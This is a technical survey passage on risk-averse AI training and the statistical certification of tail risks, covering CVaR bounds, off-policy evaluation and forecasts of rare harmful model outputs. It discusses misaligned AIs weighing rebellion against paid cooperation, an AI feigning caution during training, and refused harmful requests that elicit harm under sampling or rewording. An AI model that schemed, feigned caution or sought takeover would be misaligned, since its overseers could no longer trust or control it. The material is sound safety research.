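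Certifying the rate of toxic outputs, for instance by conformal methods, would not solve this problem if the same classifier labeled the outputs.

### Users who disagree

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one number, even when people disagree about the answer. Distributional reward models predict a range of opinion. According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), the main kinds learn a mean and variance, learn probabilities for separate categories, or combine several models. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that its predicted distributions more often have several peaks when human raters disagree more strongly, so the distributions reflect at least some real disagreement.

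A developer could use such a model to choose answers by their CVaR over people. Suppose ten people rate two answers. All ten give the first answer 3.8, while eight give the second 5 and two give it 0. The second has the higher mean, 4, but its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0, so CVaR favors the first. This helps avoid answers that a minority hates, but because the ratings are pooled, it doesn't show whether the same people are always dissatisfied.

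Comparisons between answers also contain less information than ratings. If people choose whichever answer has the higher reward for them at that moment, doubling the mean and standard deviation of every answer's reward does not change the predicted choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* therefore adds coarse quality labels to determine the scale of the rewards.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) found a more basic obstacle to protecting the worst-served users. Suppose one type of user values a short answer at 4 and a long one at 1, and another type values them at 0 and 2. The long answer is better for whoever is worse off, by 1 to 0. Adding 5 to both of the second type's values changes nobody's preferences, but it makes the short answer better for whoever is worse off, by 4 to 1. The average favors the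 short answer in both cases.

Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of the users' rewards (plus a constant) avoid this problem. Their result rules out maximizing the lowest reward, and the same argument applies to CVaR over users when α is below 1. Protecting the worst-served users therefore requires comparing how satisfied different people are, which can't be inferred from their choices between answers.

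They also proved that even the average reward can't be learned from anonymous comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, ranks answers by how often a random annotator would prefer them to a random alternative. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but DPO ranks the medium one first. Knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same annotator allows a partial correction.

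Several methods instead divide users into groups and train for the worst-served one. The survey *RLHF* (2025) describes a group-robust version of DPO in which an adversary shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss, and the model minimizes the weighted loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices, so it is easier than reward to compare between groups. But if a group's members disagree with one another or answer carelessly, the group will have a high loss that no single model can remove, and the adversary may give it most of the weight.

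The worst-served group is often one with little data. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that a single reward model gives groups influence in proportion to their share of the data. In a controlled test, training separate rewards narrowed the gaps between groups, but separate rewards are hard to estimate for small groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that an earlier method, which maximizes the lowest group reward, performs significantly worse when the amounts of data are very unequal. It proposes learning features that all groups share, so that data from large groups also help estimate the rewards of small ones.

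A model can match a population's overall opinions without serving each group within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give an example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* where two equally large groups choose option A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A model that reverses these probabilities matches the overall 50:50 split exactly but is wrong by 0.6 for both groups.

### AIs that are cautious about resources

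"Risk-averse AI" can also mean an AI that is cautious about its own gains and losses. A developer who fine-tunes a model with CVaR is cautious about the quality of its answers, but the model could still be willing to gamble with money or power. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to value each additional unit of resources, such as money or computing power, less than the one before. They aim to limit the damage if an AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers didn't intend. A misaligned AI trained this way might prefer a likely payment for cooperating to a gamble on rebellion.

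They recommend the utility function u(w) = 1 − exp(−βw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, and use β = 0.01 as an example. Ranking gambles by their expected utility under this function is the same as ranking them by entropic risk. With that β, the AI would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, but would take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Its utility never exceeds 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If the AI believes there is a 51% chance that humans will pay it a promised x dollars, cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. If the AI were 90% confident of being paid, about $82 would be enough. An AI that valued resources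 in proportion to their amount would want more than half the universe even if payment were certain.

CVaR would not serve this purpose. At α = 0.05, cooperating and rebelling would both score 0, because each has at least a 49% chance of leaving the AI with nothing. The recommended function also satisfies the independence axiom, which CVaR violates. Under that function, the AI's existing wealth does not affect its choices between gambles, so trainers can tell which answer to reward without knowing what the AI already owns.

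Thornley and MacAskill discuss several objections:

- A very powerful AI might be more confident of a successful rebellion than of being paid, and then no payment would work. They reply that less powerful AIs will probably come first, and that humans could pay those AIs to reveal their goals and help with safety research.
- An outsider could offer a larger payment. They reply that the AI cares more about whether it will be paid than about how much. If it trusts the outsider less than its developers, even an offer of the universe may not be enough.
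- The AI might decide that its preferences are foolish, since it would turn down a 50% chance of the universe for a 51% chance of $394. They reply that these preferences are consistent and cannot be exploited. An AI that refuses a gamble once would also refuse many independent copies of it, so repetition gives it no reason to change its mind.
- The AI might refuse useful instructions that slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe. Payment helps if the AI could use it to soften the catastrophe, but they concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem. They advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the sole goal of maximizing welfare.
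- An ambitious AI could pretend to be cautious during training. They hope to instill caution before an AI understands its situation well enough to do this, though they acknowledge that the order in which AIs learn such things is speculative.

Too much caution would also be a problem. An AI with a much higher β might choose a near-certain $10 from stealing over a 51% chance of $394 from cooperating.

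### From small stakes to large ones

The proposal depends on caution carrying over to much larger stakes, because developers can't safely offer an AI real opportunities to take over the world during training. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with hypothetical gambles. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on prizes of up to $100, then offered it prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The table shows how often it chose the safer "Cooperate" option at the largest stakes:

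| Training method | Chose to cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Examples of cautious answers | 70% |
| Examples including ties between options | 70% |
| DPO, preferring cautious answers to risk-neutral ones | 52% |
| Adding a "caution" direction to the model's internal activity | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from Google and Meta. The increase is large, but a 70% rate is far too low for a safeguard. If each choice were independent, an AI with ten opportunities to rebel would refuse all ten only about 3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the caution is not yet consistent enough to rely on.

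The test is also simpler than the range of stakes suggests. Under the target utility function, all prizes above about $1,000 are worth nearly the same, so a model can often find the right answer by comparing probabilities and ignoring the amounts. That rule might be enough to prevent a rebellion, but a real opportunity to rebel would not come with a list of options and their probabilities.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) examined whether cautious models stay cautious when the format changes. They wrote a description of a cautious character and trained four newer models to behave as though they had been given that description. The training included no menus of gambles with stated probabilities. They then tested the models on decisions inside larger documents, actions through software tools, and risks described in words.

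On these altered tests, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. When given no menu of options, the directly trained models often put their whole budget on the gamble.

After character training, the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. That could make deals harder, because Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying payment for work that humans can't yet evaluate, such as alignment research. With a five-year delay and a discount rate of 10% a year, the $394 payment would have to rise to about $633, and a higher discount rate would raise it further.

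## Certifying a policy's tail from a finite sample

After training a policy, a developer can test it and compute a certificate, an upper bound on its tail losses that holds with a stated probability. Most research on certification measures losses instead of rewards, so CVaR in this section is the average of the largest fraction α of losses. The developer wants to show that this average is below some limit.

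### Testing a frozen policy

The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the loss, the tail level α, the confidence level and the highest acceptable CVaR.
2. Freeze the policy.
3. Run it on fresh cases, drawn independently from the conditions in which it will operate.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on its CVaR.
5. Accept the policy if the bound is below the limit.

A policy that fails the last step isn't necessarily unsafe. The sample may be too small to show that it is safe.

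The observed CVaR can't replace the bound, partly because a sample can miss a rare disaster. The observed CVaR also tends to be too low. Suppose the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the true CVaR at α = 0.5 is 1. With two test runs, the observed CVaR is the larger of the two losses. This is 0 a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.75. For any distribution, the observed CVaR is on average at or below the true one, because CVaR is a minimum over thresholds b, and the best b for a sample partly fits the chance variation in that sample.

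### Choosing among many policies

Suppose a developer tests 100 policies on the same data, and the true CVaR of each is slightly above the limit. At 95% confidence, each policy has up to a 5% chance of passing by mistake. If each chance is 5% and the errors are independent, at least one policy passes with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so a developer who deploys whichever policy passes has almost no protection.

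One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the 100 policies, so that each must pass at 99.95% confidence. Another is to choose a policy using one set of cases and test only that policy on a second set.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the second approach to decide whether AI agents were reliable enough to audit medical records. The agent answers questions such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan, and gives each answer a confidence score. Answers below a cutoff go to a human reviewer, who is assumed to be right 90% of the time. For each of 16 systems, the researchers used 375 cases to choose the cutoff that sent the fewest answers to reviewers, then tested that cutoff, unchanged, on 375 other cases. A system qualified if the 95% lower confidence bound on its share of correct results, including those from human review, was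 at least 76%.

The language model GLM-5.2 scored 76.2% on the second set, but its lower bound was 72.5%, so it did not qualify. The other 15 systems qualified, although one did so only by sending every case to a human. Most qualified because the researchers had left a margin by choosing cutoffs that reached 81% on the first set. Across a range of targets, 95% of the choices made with this margin qualified, compared with 46% of those made without it.

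This test concerns average reliability. Chatrath and colleagues also allow an optional limit on CVaR, but that limit would need a loss that distinguishes minor errors from serious ones. Otherwise all 16 systems would have the same CVaR at α = 0.05, because each is wrong more than 5% of the time.

### A bound from a confidence band

The simplest bound on CVaR starts from a limit on the whole loss distribution. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and a developer has n independent runs. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

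true share of losses above t ≤ observed share above t + ε, for every t at once, where ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

This limit is called a confidence band, and ε is its width. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), 1,000 runs give a width of 0.039.

The worst distribution that the band permits comes from taking a probability of ε away from the smallest observed losses and moving it to a loss of 1. CVaR never falls when losses rise, so the CVaR of this pessimistic distribution is at least as high as the true CVaR whenever the band holds. Its worst fraction α consists of a probability ε at a loss of 1 and the worst α − ε of the observed losses, which gives

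upper bound = [ε × 1 + (α − ε) × C] / α

where C is the average of the worst fraction α − ε of the observed losses. If ε is α or more, the bound is 1 and the test shows nothing.

Even if every test run has a loss of 0, the bound can't fall below ε/α. At 95% confidence and α = 0.05, this floor is:

| Test runs | Width of the band | Lowest possible bound on CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 600 | Above 0.05 | 1 |
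| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 0.0039 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.02 |

If the worst observed losses average 0.4, the bound is 0.86 with 1,000 runs and 0.45 with 100,000. Halving the gap between the bound and that average takes four times as many runs, as does keeping the gap the same when α is halved.

Because the band covers every t at once, it also gives valid bounds on the mean and on the CVaR at every other α. If a regulator asks about the worst 1% instead of the worst 5%, the developer can answer without new runs, though the bound will be weaker. Testing several policies means splitting the permitted error among them. With 500 policies, each gets 0.0001 instead of 0.05, so keeping the band equally narrow takes about three times as many runs of each policy.

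The bound makes no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution, but it assumes that the runs are independent. If a taxi company records 100 trips on each of ten days, and the weather affects every trip on a given day, the 1,000 trips may be worth little more than ten independent observations. Chatrath and colleagues therefore don't count repeated runs on the same case as separate cases. They also require the analysis to treat related cases, such as those from one patient or hospital, as a cluster.

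### Narrower bands in the tail

Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, earlier bounded CVaR directly, without first bounding the whole distribution. For losses between 0 and 1, Brown's upper bound is the observed CVaR plus √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn)). With 1,000 runs, α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this adds 0.64. If all the observed losses are 0, the bound is 0.64, compared with 0.77 from the band. But Brown's bound adds the same amount whatever the observed losses are. If the observed tail losses are all 0.5, Brown's bound is 1.14, which is above the maximum loss, while the band gives 0.89.

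Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived new upper and lower bounds. Their lower bound is always tighter than Brown's, and their upper bound was significantly tighter in most of their experiments. They wrote the bounds as weighted sums of the sorted observations, but *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) points out that this amounts to shifting the distribution by the DKW width, as in the derivation above. Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, reported that as α shrinks, the 2019 interval grows in proportion to 1/α and Brown's only in proportion to 1/√α, which gives Brown's the advantage for very small tails. At 95% confidence, when the observed losses are close to 0, Brown's upper bound is lower for any α below about 0.07.

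The DKW band has the same width everywhere, but sampling error is smaller in the tail. In a sample of 1,000, the observed share of losses above the median has a standard error of 0.016, while the share above the 99th percentile has a standard error of 0.003. A band can therefore be much narrower in the upper tail without failing more often.

With 1,000 runs, a developer can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of future losses will exceed the largest observed loss. If all the test losses were 0, the CVaR at α = 0.05 would then be at most 0.003/0.05, or 0.06, instead of 0.77. This method uses the whole 5% error probability on one observation, so it gives no useful limit when the largest loss is already close to 1. Dividing the error probability equally among all 1,000 sorted losses gives a limit at every rank, and the bound for a sample of zeros is still only 0.20. The Berk–Jones band also treats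 every rank equally, but it accounts for the tendency of limits at neighboring ranks to fail together. It can therefore allow each rank a larger error probability, which makes the bound at least as tight.

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) turned such bands into a general method. The method computes a band for each candidate model, converts it into an upper limit on every quantile of the loss, and takes a weighted average of those limits. The developer can choose any nonnegative weights, including those that give a bound on the mean, VaR or CVaR. The paper also introduced a truncated Berk–Jones band, which ignores the ranks below the tail and allots all the permitted error to the rest.

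In one experiment, a model listed the objects in a photograph, and the developer had to choose one of 500 cutoffs for how sure the model must be before it lists an object. The loss was the average of two shares: the objects present that the model missed and the absent ones that it listed. The researchers used 500 labeled photographs to choose the cutoff and bound its CVaR at α = 0.1 with 95% confidence, dividing the permitted error among the 500 cutoffs. They then measured the CVaR on 1,500 other photographs:

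| Method | Guaranteed CVaR | CVaR on other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DKW limits at 50 separate levels | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Band of equal width | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Limits from single sorted losses at 50 levels | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Berk–Jones band | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones band | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The 0.97 is almost exactly the floor given by the formula. With 500 photographs and 500 cutoffs, ε is 0.096, so the bound can't be lower than 0.96. The best band more than halves the bound, but it is still twice the measured CVaR. Over 1,000 repetitions, none of the CVaR guarantees failed, although a 95% confidence level permits 50 failures. This is partly because the correction for multiple cutoffs allows for 500 separate chances of error, even though similar cutoffs make nearly the same errors.

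Weak bounds also lead to worse choices of cutoff. With the DKW limits, every cutoff had a guaranteed CVaR of 1, so the guarantees could not be used to rank them, and the cutoff chosen this way had more than twice the CVaR of the best. The guarantees also depend on which measure is used to choose the cutoff. In a test on recognizing emotions in Reddit comments, choosing the cutoff with the lowest bound on the mean gave guarantees of 0.15 for the mean and 0.70 for CVaR. Choosing by the bound on CVaR instead gave 0.24 for the mean and 0.57 for CVaR.

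### Large and unlimited losses

If the maximum possible loss is M instead of 1, the floor becomes εM/α, so M affects the bound even if a loss that large never occurs. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Robustness Starts with the Objective* when certifying rules that a language model had written for managing computer systems, such as how to pack virtual machines onto servers.

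The loss for each new rule was its cost minus that of an existing rule run on the same workloads. If the CVaR of this difference is below 0, the new rule has a lower average cost, and its gap from the best possible solution has a lower CVaR than the existing rule's gap. The second result can be shown without finding the best solution, because the new rule's gap is the existing rule's gap plus this difference, and the CVaR of a sum of losses is at most the sum of their CVaRs.

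Karimi and colleagues tested on about 28,000 fresh workloads per problem, with α = 0.05 and 99% confidence. That makes ε about 0.009, so M, the worst possible cost increase, gets 18% of the weight in the bound. They worked out M from each rule's code. Some rules compute both the old and new solutions and keep the old one when it is better, so M is 0 and there is no penalty. In a server-placement problem, three of the five new rules had such a check. For the other two, M was 134,000 units of distance, which adds about 24,300 to the bound.

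All five server-placement rules had a negative CVaR in the sample, but only three passed. In a problem about matching arriving requests, the worst possible loss M was 4 for two of the five rules and between 328 and 336 for the other three. Two rules passed, the same number as had a small M, which suggests that M decided these results more than observed performance did. A fallback that limits the damage may therefore do more to help certify a policy than extra testing, since halving M reduces the penalty as much as quadrupling the number of runs.

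Of the 35 rules, 24 passed, with at least two passing in six of the seven problems. The researchers had dropped an eighth problem before writing any rules for it. In that problem, the existing rule was already optimal on at least 35.5% of the workloads, where a new rule could at best tie, so the worst 5% of differences could not average below 0 and no rule could have passed.

When losses have no known maximum, no sample can bound CVaR without some other assumption. An event with a one-in-a-million chance and a loss of a billion adds about 20,000 to the CVaR at α = 0.05, yet there is a 99.9% chance that it won't occur in 1,000 test runs. Developers can instead assume that very large losses are rare enough for some average to have a known limit. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) used such an assumption to derive a bound for an estimator that truncates extreme observations.

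Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, worked out how much data this takes. They assume that the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + λ has a known limit, where a smaller λ allows heavier tails. The error in the estimated CVaR then shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ/(1+λ)):

| λ | Error shrinks in proportion to | Data needed to halve the error |
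|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 0.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| 0.1 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times as much |

The error is also proportional to 1/α. Mulumudi and colleagues proved that no method can improve on these rates without stronger assumptions. If successive observations depend on one another but the dependence fades quickly, the same rates hold with n replaced by roughly n/log n.

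They also considered data in which someone has corrupted a small share of the observations. Their estimator divides the sample into blocks, caps extreme values, averages each block and takes the median of the averages, so a few bad blocks have little effect. Some error remains no matter how large the sample is, because more data does not reduce the corrupted share.

Heavy tails can also make the choice of policy unstable. Mulumudi and colleagues constructed a case in which one of two options has the lower CVaR, but changing a single observation can reverse which one looks better. The probability of drawing a sample this fragile falls no faster than n^(−λ), apart from logarithmic factors. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as much data makes such a sample only about ten times less likely. The assumed limit on the average is the weakest part of any such guarantee because the data can't confirm it.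 If a developer sets it too low, the bound may be false.

### Inequality and differences between groups

A low CVaR doesn't show whether losses are spread evenly. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) extends quantile risk control to measures of inequality, including the Gini coefficient, which is half the average difference between two people's losses, divided by the mean loss. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same loss and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has all of it.

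With q(p) as the p-quantile of the loss, the formula is

Gini coefficient = [∫ 2p q(p) dp / ∫ q(p) dp] − 1

Deng and colleagues bound this ratio using both upper and lower limits on the quantiles, with the highest permitted quantiles in the numerator and the lowest in the denominator. An upper limit alone is not enough, because raising every quantile also raises the mean in the denominator.

The bound can be loose. Suppose half of a population has a loss of 0.1 and the other half has 0.3, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25/0.2 − 1 = 0.25. If the band allows every quantile to be 0.02 higher or lower, the bound is 0.27/0.18 − 1 = 0.5. The calculation uses the top of the band in the numerator and the bottom in the denominator, although the quantiles can't be at both ends at once.

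The bound on the difference between two groups works in a similar way. It compares the top of one group's band with the bottom of the other's, in both directions, and takes the larger gap. Deng and colleagues tested it on a model that estimates the probability that an online comment is toxic, using 100 comments from each of four groups defined by whether they mention Black or white women or men. The loss is the squared error of the estimate. They chose among 50 versions of the model and compared three kinds of band:

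| Method | Bound on average loss across groups | Bound on largest gap between group medians |
|---|---|---|
| DKW | 0.37 | 0.909 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.35 | 0.075 |
| Optimized band | 0.33 | 0.016 |
| Observed in the sample | 0.20 | 0.00004 |

A small neural network produces the optimized band by adjusting the width at each rank to make the final bound as low as possible while keeping the total error within the permitted 5%. The guarantee holds only if the adjustment does not depend on the losses that the band is then used to certify.

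Tails are much harder to certify than medians, so a small group can have a reliable guarantee about its typical member but almost none about its worst-off quarter. For 100 comments that mention Black women, the bound on the CVaR at α = 0.25 was 0.91 with the Berk–Jones band and 0.86 with the optimized band, when the highest possible loss is 1.

In a test classifying cell images, Deng and colleagues chose the version with the lowest bound on the mean loss plus 0.2 times the Gini coefficient. They included the mean so that a version could not be chosen just for doing equally badly on every image. This spread the losses more evenly than choosing by the mean alone.

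### Filtering a language model's answers

In 2025, Chen, Shen and colleagues proposed conformal tail risk control, which uses an automatic toxicity classifier only as a filter and bases the certificate on human ratings.

The language model generates several answers to each prompt, the classifier scores them, and the system discards every answer with a toxicity score above a cutoff. People rate the answers to a calibration set of prompts. The developer looks for the loosest cutoff at which the CVaR of the human ratings is below the limit with the stated confidence. If the classifier is poor, the cutoff must be strict and the system discards many harmless answers, but the limit still applies to human ratings of harm.

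If the loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the answers that remain, a stricter cutoff never raises the loss. The developer can therefore start with the strictest cutoff and loosen it until the bound first reaches the limit. A mistake then requires the bound to fail at the cutoff where the true CVaR crosses the limit, so the developer doesn't need to divide the permitted error among all the cutoffs.

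Chen and colleagues' bound relies on the fact that a weighted average of sorted losses roughly follows a bell curve in large samples. It is tighter than a bound from a DKW or Berk–Jones band, but its stated confidence is only approximate in small samples. The guarantee also holds only if the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts and neither the language model nor the classifier changes.

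### Using logged data

Sometimes a developer can't test a new policy directly. A hospital, for example, would not try an unproven treatment rule on thousands of patients just to measure the tail of its outcomes. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates that tail from records of decisions made under an earlier policy.

The basic tool is importance weighting. Each recorded case gets a weight equal to the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the earlier policy would. If a hospital gave a drug to a random fifth of its patients, and a new rule would give it to everyone, each treated patient gets a weight of 5 and each untreated patient a weight of 0. The estimated share of losses above t under the new rule is the total weight of the patients whose loss was above t, divided by the number of recorded patients.

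Chandak and colleagues used this in 2021 to bound the whole loss distribution of a new policy. They computed a confidence bound on the weighted average at each of several values of t, dividing the permitted error among them. The share of losses above t can only fall as t rises, so these bounds also limit the share at every value in between. Together they form a confidence band, from which CVaR is calculated in the same way as with fresh runs.

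Large weights make the band much wider. With weights of up to 5, the simplest bounds on an average need 25 times as much data, so 25,000 recorded patients give a floor of 0.77 or more, no better than 1,000 fresh runs. Bounds that account for the variance of the weights need closer to 5 times as much. The problem is worse for policies that act many times, because the weight of a run is the product, over every step, of the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the earlier policy's. If the new policy would take each recorded action with probability 0.9 and the earlier one took it with probability 0.5, a run of ten steps has a weight of 357, and a few such runs can determine the whole estimate.

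The guarantee assumes that the developer knows how likely the earlier policy was to take each action, and that the earlier policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy would take. Randomized trials and many computer systems record these probabilities, but in ordinary medical practice an analyst has to estimate them. The stated confidence then becomes approximate, even with the debiased estimators used to learn treatment rules.

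Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2020), in *Learning Robust Decision Policies from Observational Data*, took a different approach, producing a limit on the loss for each decision instead of one bound for the whole policy. For each treatment a new patient could receive, their method does the following:

1. Take the past patients who received that treatment, and weight them to represent everyone.
2. Predict the loss as a weighted average of past losses, and measure how far each past patient's loss was from the prediction.
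3. Find the largest loss for the new patient that would not be unusually far from the prediction, given those errors and the chosen α.

That loss is the limit, and the rule chooses the treatment with the lowest limit. If few similar patients received a treatment, the new patient's own weight dominates the calculation and the limit rises to the highest possible loss. The rule therefore avoids treatments with too little evidence.

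In a simulation with 200 patients, untreated patients had slightly better blood pressure on average, but their results varied a hundred times as much as those of treated patients. A rule that minimized average loss therefore treated nobody. At α = 0.2, Osama and colleagues' rule treated men aged 41 to 54 and all women in the data's age range. They also tested the method on records of premature and low-birth-weight infants, with simulated outcomes. Losses exceeded the limit in 18.6% of cases, within the 20% target, even though the weights came from an imperfect model.

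Like VaR, these limits don't restrict how large the losses above them can be. The 20% is also an average over patients, and the rate could be much higher for some kinds of patient. Like the weighted bounds and the methods for learning treatment rules, this method assumes unconfoundedness.

Osama and colleagues present the 20% as a guarantee for the rule, but their proof covers only a single treatment given to everyone. Choosing the lower of two limits for each patient favors limits that are too low by chance, as happens when choosing among many policies on one set of data. With two treatments, the proof guarantees only that losses exceed the limit at most 40% of the time. A developer who needs a 20% guarantee can compute each limit at α = 0.1.

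## Extending a bound to larger or different deployments

A certificate describes the test conditions, so it can mislead a developer who uses the policy far more often than it was tested, or in conditions the tests did not include.

Suppose a policy passes all of 1,000 independent tests. The developer can be 95% confident that it fails at most 0.3% of the time, because a policy with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in about 95% or more of such sets of 1,000 tests. But at a rate of 0.3%, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. To be 95% confident that the policy averages no more than one failure per million uses, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

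### Making rare failures common

Language models answer billions of queries a day, so very rare failures matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. None of the requests used tricks to get around the training. The researchers first took one answer per request, choosing the most likely token at each step, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random:

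| Model | Requests with a harmful first answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. It applies the same weighting that off-policy evaluation applies to old records, except that the developer chooses which policy to sample from. Suppose a model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries. Five hundred tries would show no harmful answer about 95% of the time. Suppose the developer then makes an unsafe version of the model that answers harmfully half the time. If each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, it gets a weight of 1/5,000. Five hundred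 tries give about 250 harmful answers with a total weight of about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues create the unsafe version by shifting the original model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. A stronger shift makes the answers more harmful but less like the original model's, so the weights vary more and the estimate becomes less reliable. An automatic search chooses a shift that balances these effects. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

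The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it does not test the smallest estimates, one of which was five in a trillion. The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on another model to classify answers as harmful.

Even an accurate estimate for one request is a poor predictor for similar requests. When another language model reworded each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million to 19%.

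### Forecasting from the highest test values

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how dangerous the worst query will be in a deployment much larger than the test. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds with a particular harmful behavior. This probability is informative even if no sampled answer is harmful.

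They then convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, implies that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the forecast.

For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight-line extrapolation multiplies it by two-thirds again for each further factor of ten, so the forecast probability is about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

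Jones and colleagues tested this with queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, were too low 72% of the time.

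Many low-risk queries can together make harm likely, even when the riskiest single query is unlikely to cause it. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

For most of these tests, they used the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. Importance sampling can estimate the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the second group closely resembled one in the first.

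### Training a model to fail predictably

The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that the test set is large enough to include the most dangerous kinds. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a far more dangerous kind than the rest. A test set of 1,000 would include no such queries about 90% of the time, and a line fitted to the scores of the ordinary queries would not predict theirs.

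Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on prompts that users had sent to a chatbot and that a filter had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

The proposed solution is to change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. Training repeatedly splits a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, uses the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without protection against this, the forecast error fell, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks the part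 of each update that would directly raise a task's risk score.

In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. A few prompts in each set were much more effective attacks than the others, so a test set of 44 usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk reduced the error by less than a factor of 6, although both methods lowered the highest risk by about 40 orders of magnitude.

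The advantage was smaller in a navigation task where about 0.15% of layouts contained many traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for training the agent to maximize its return. After a simple statistical correction to both forecasts, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for return maximization. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

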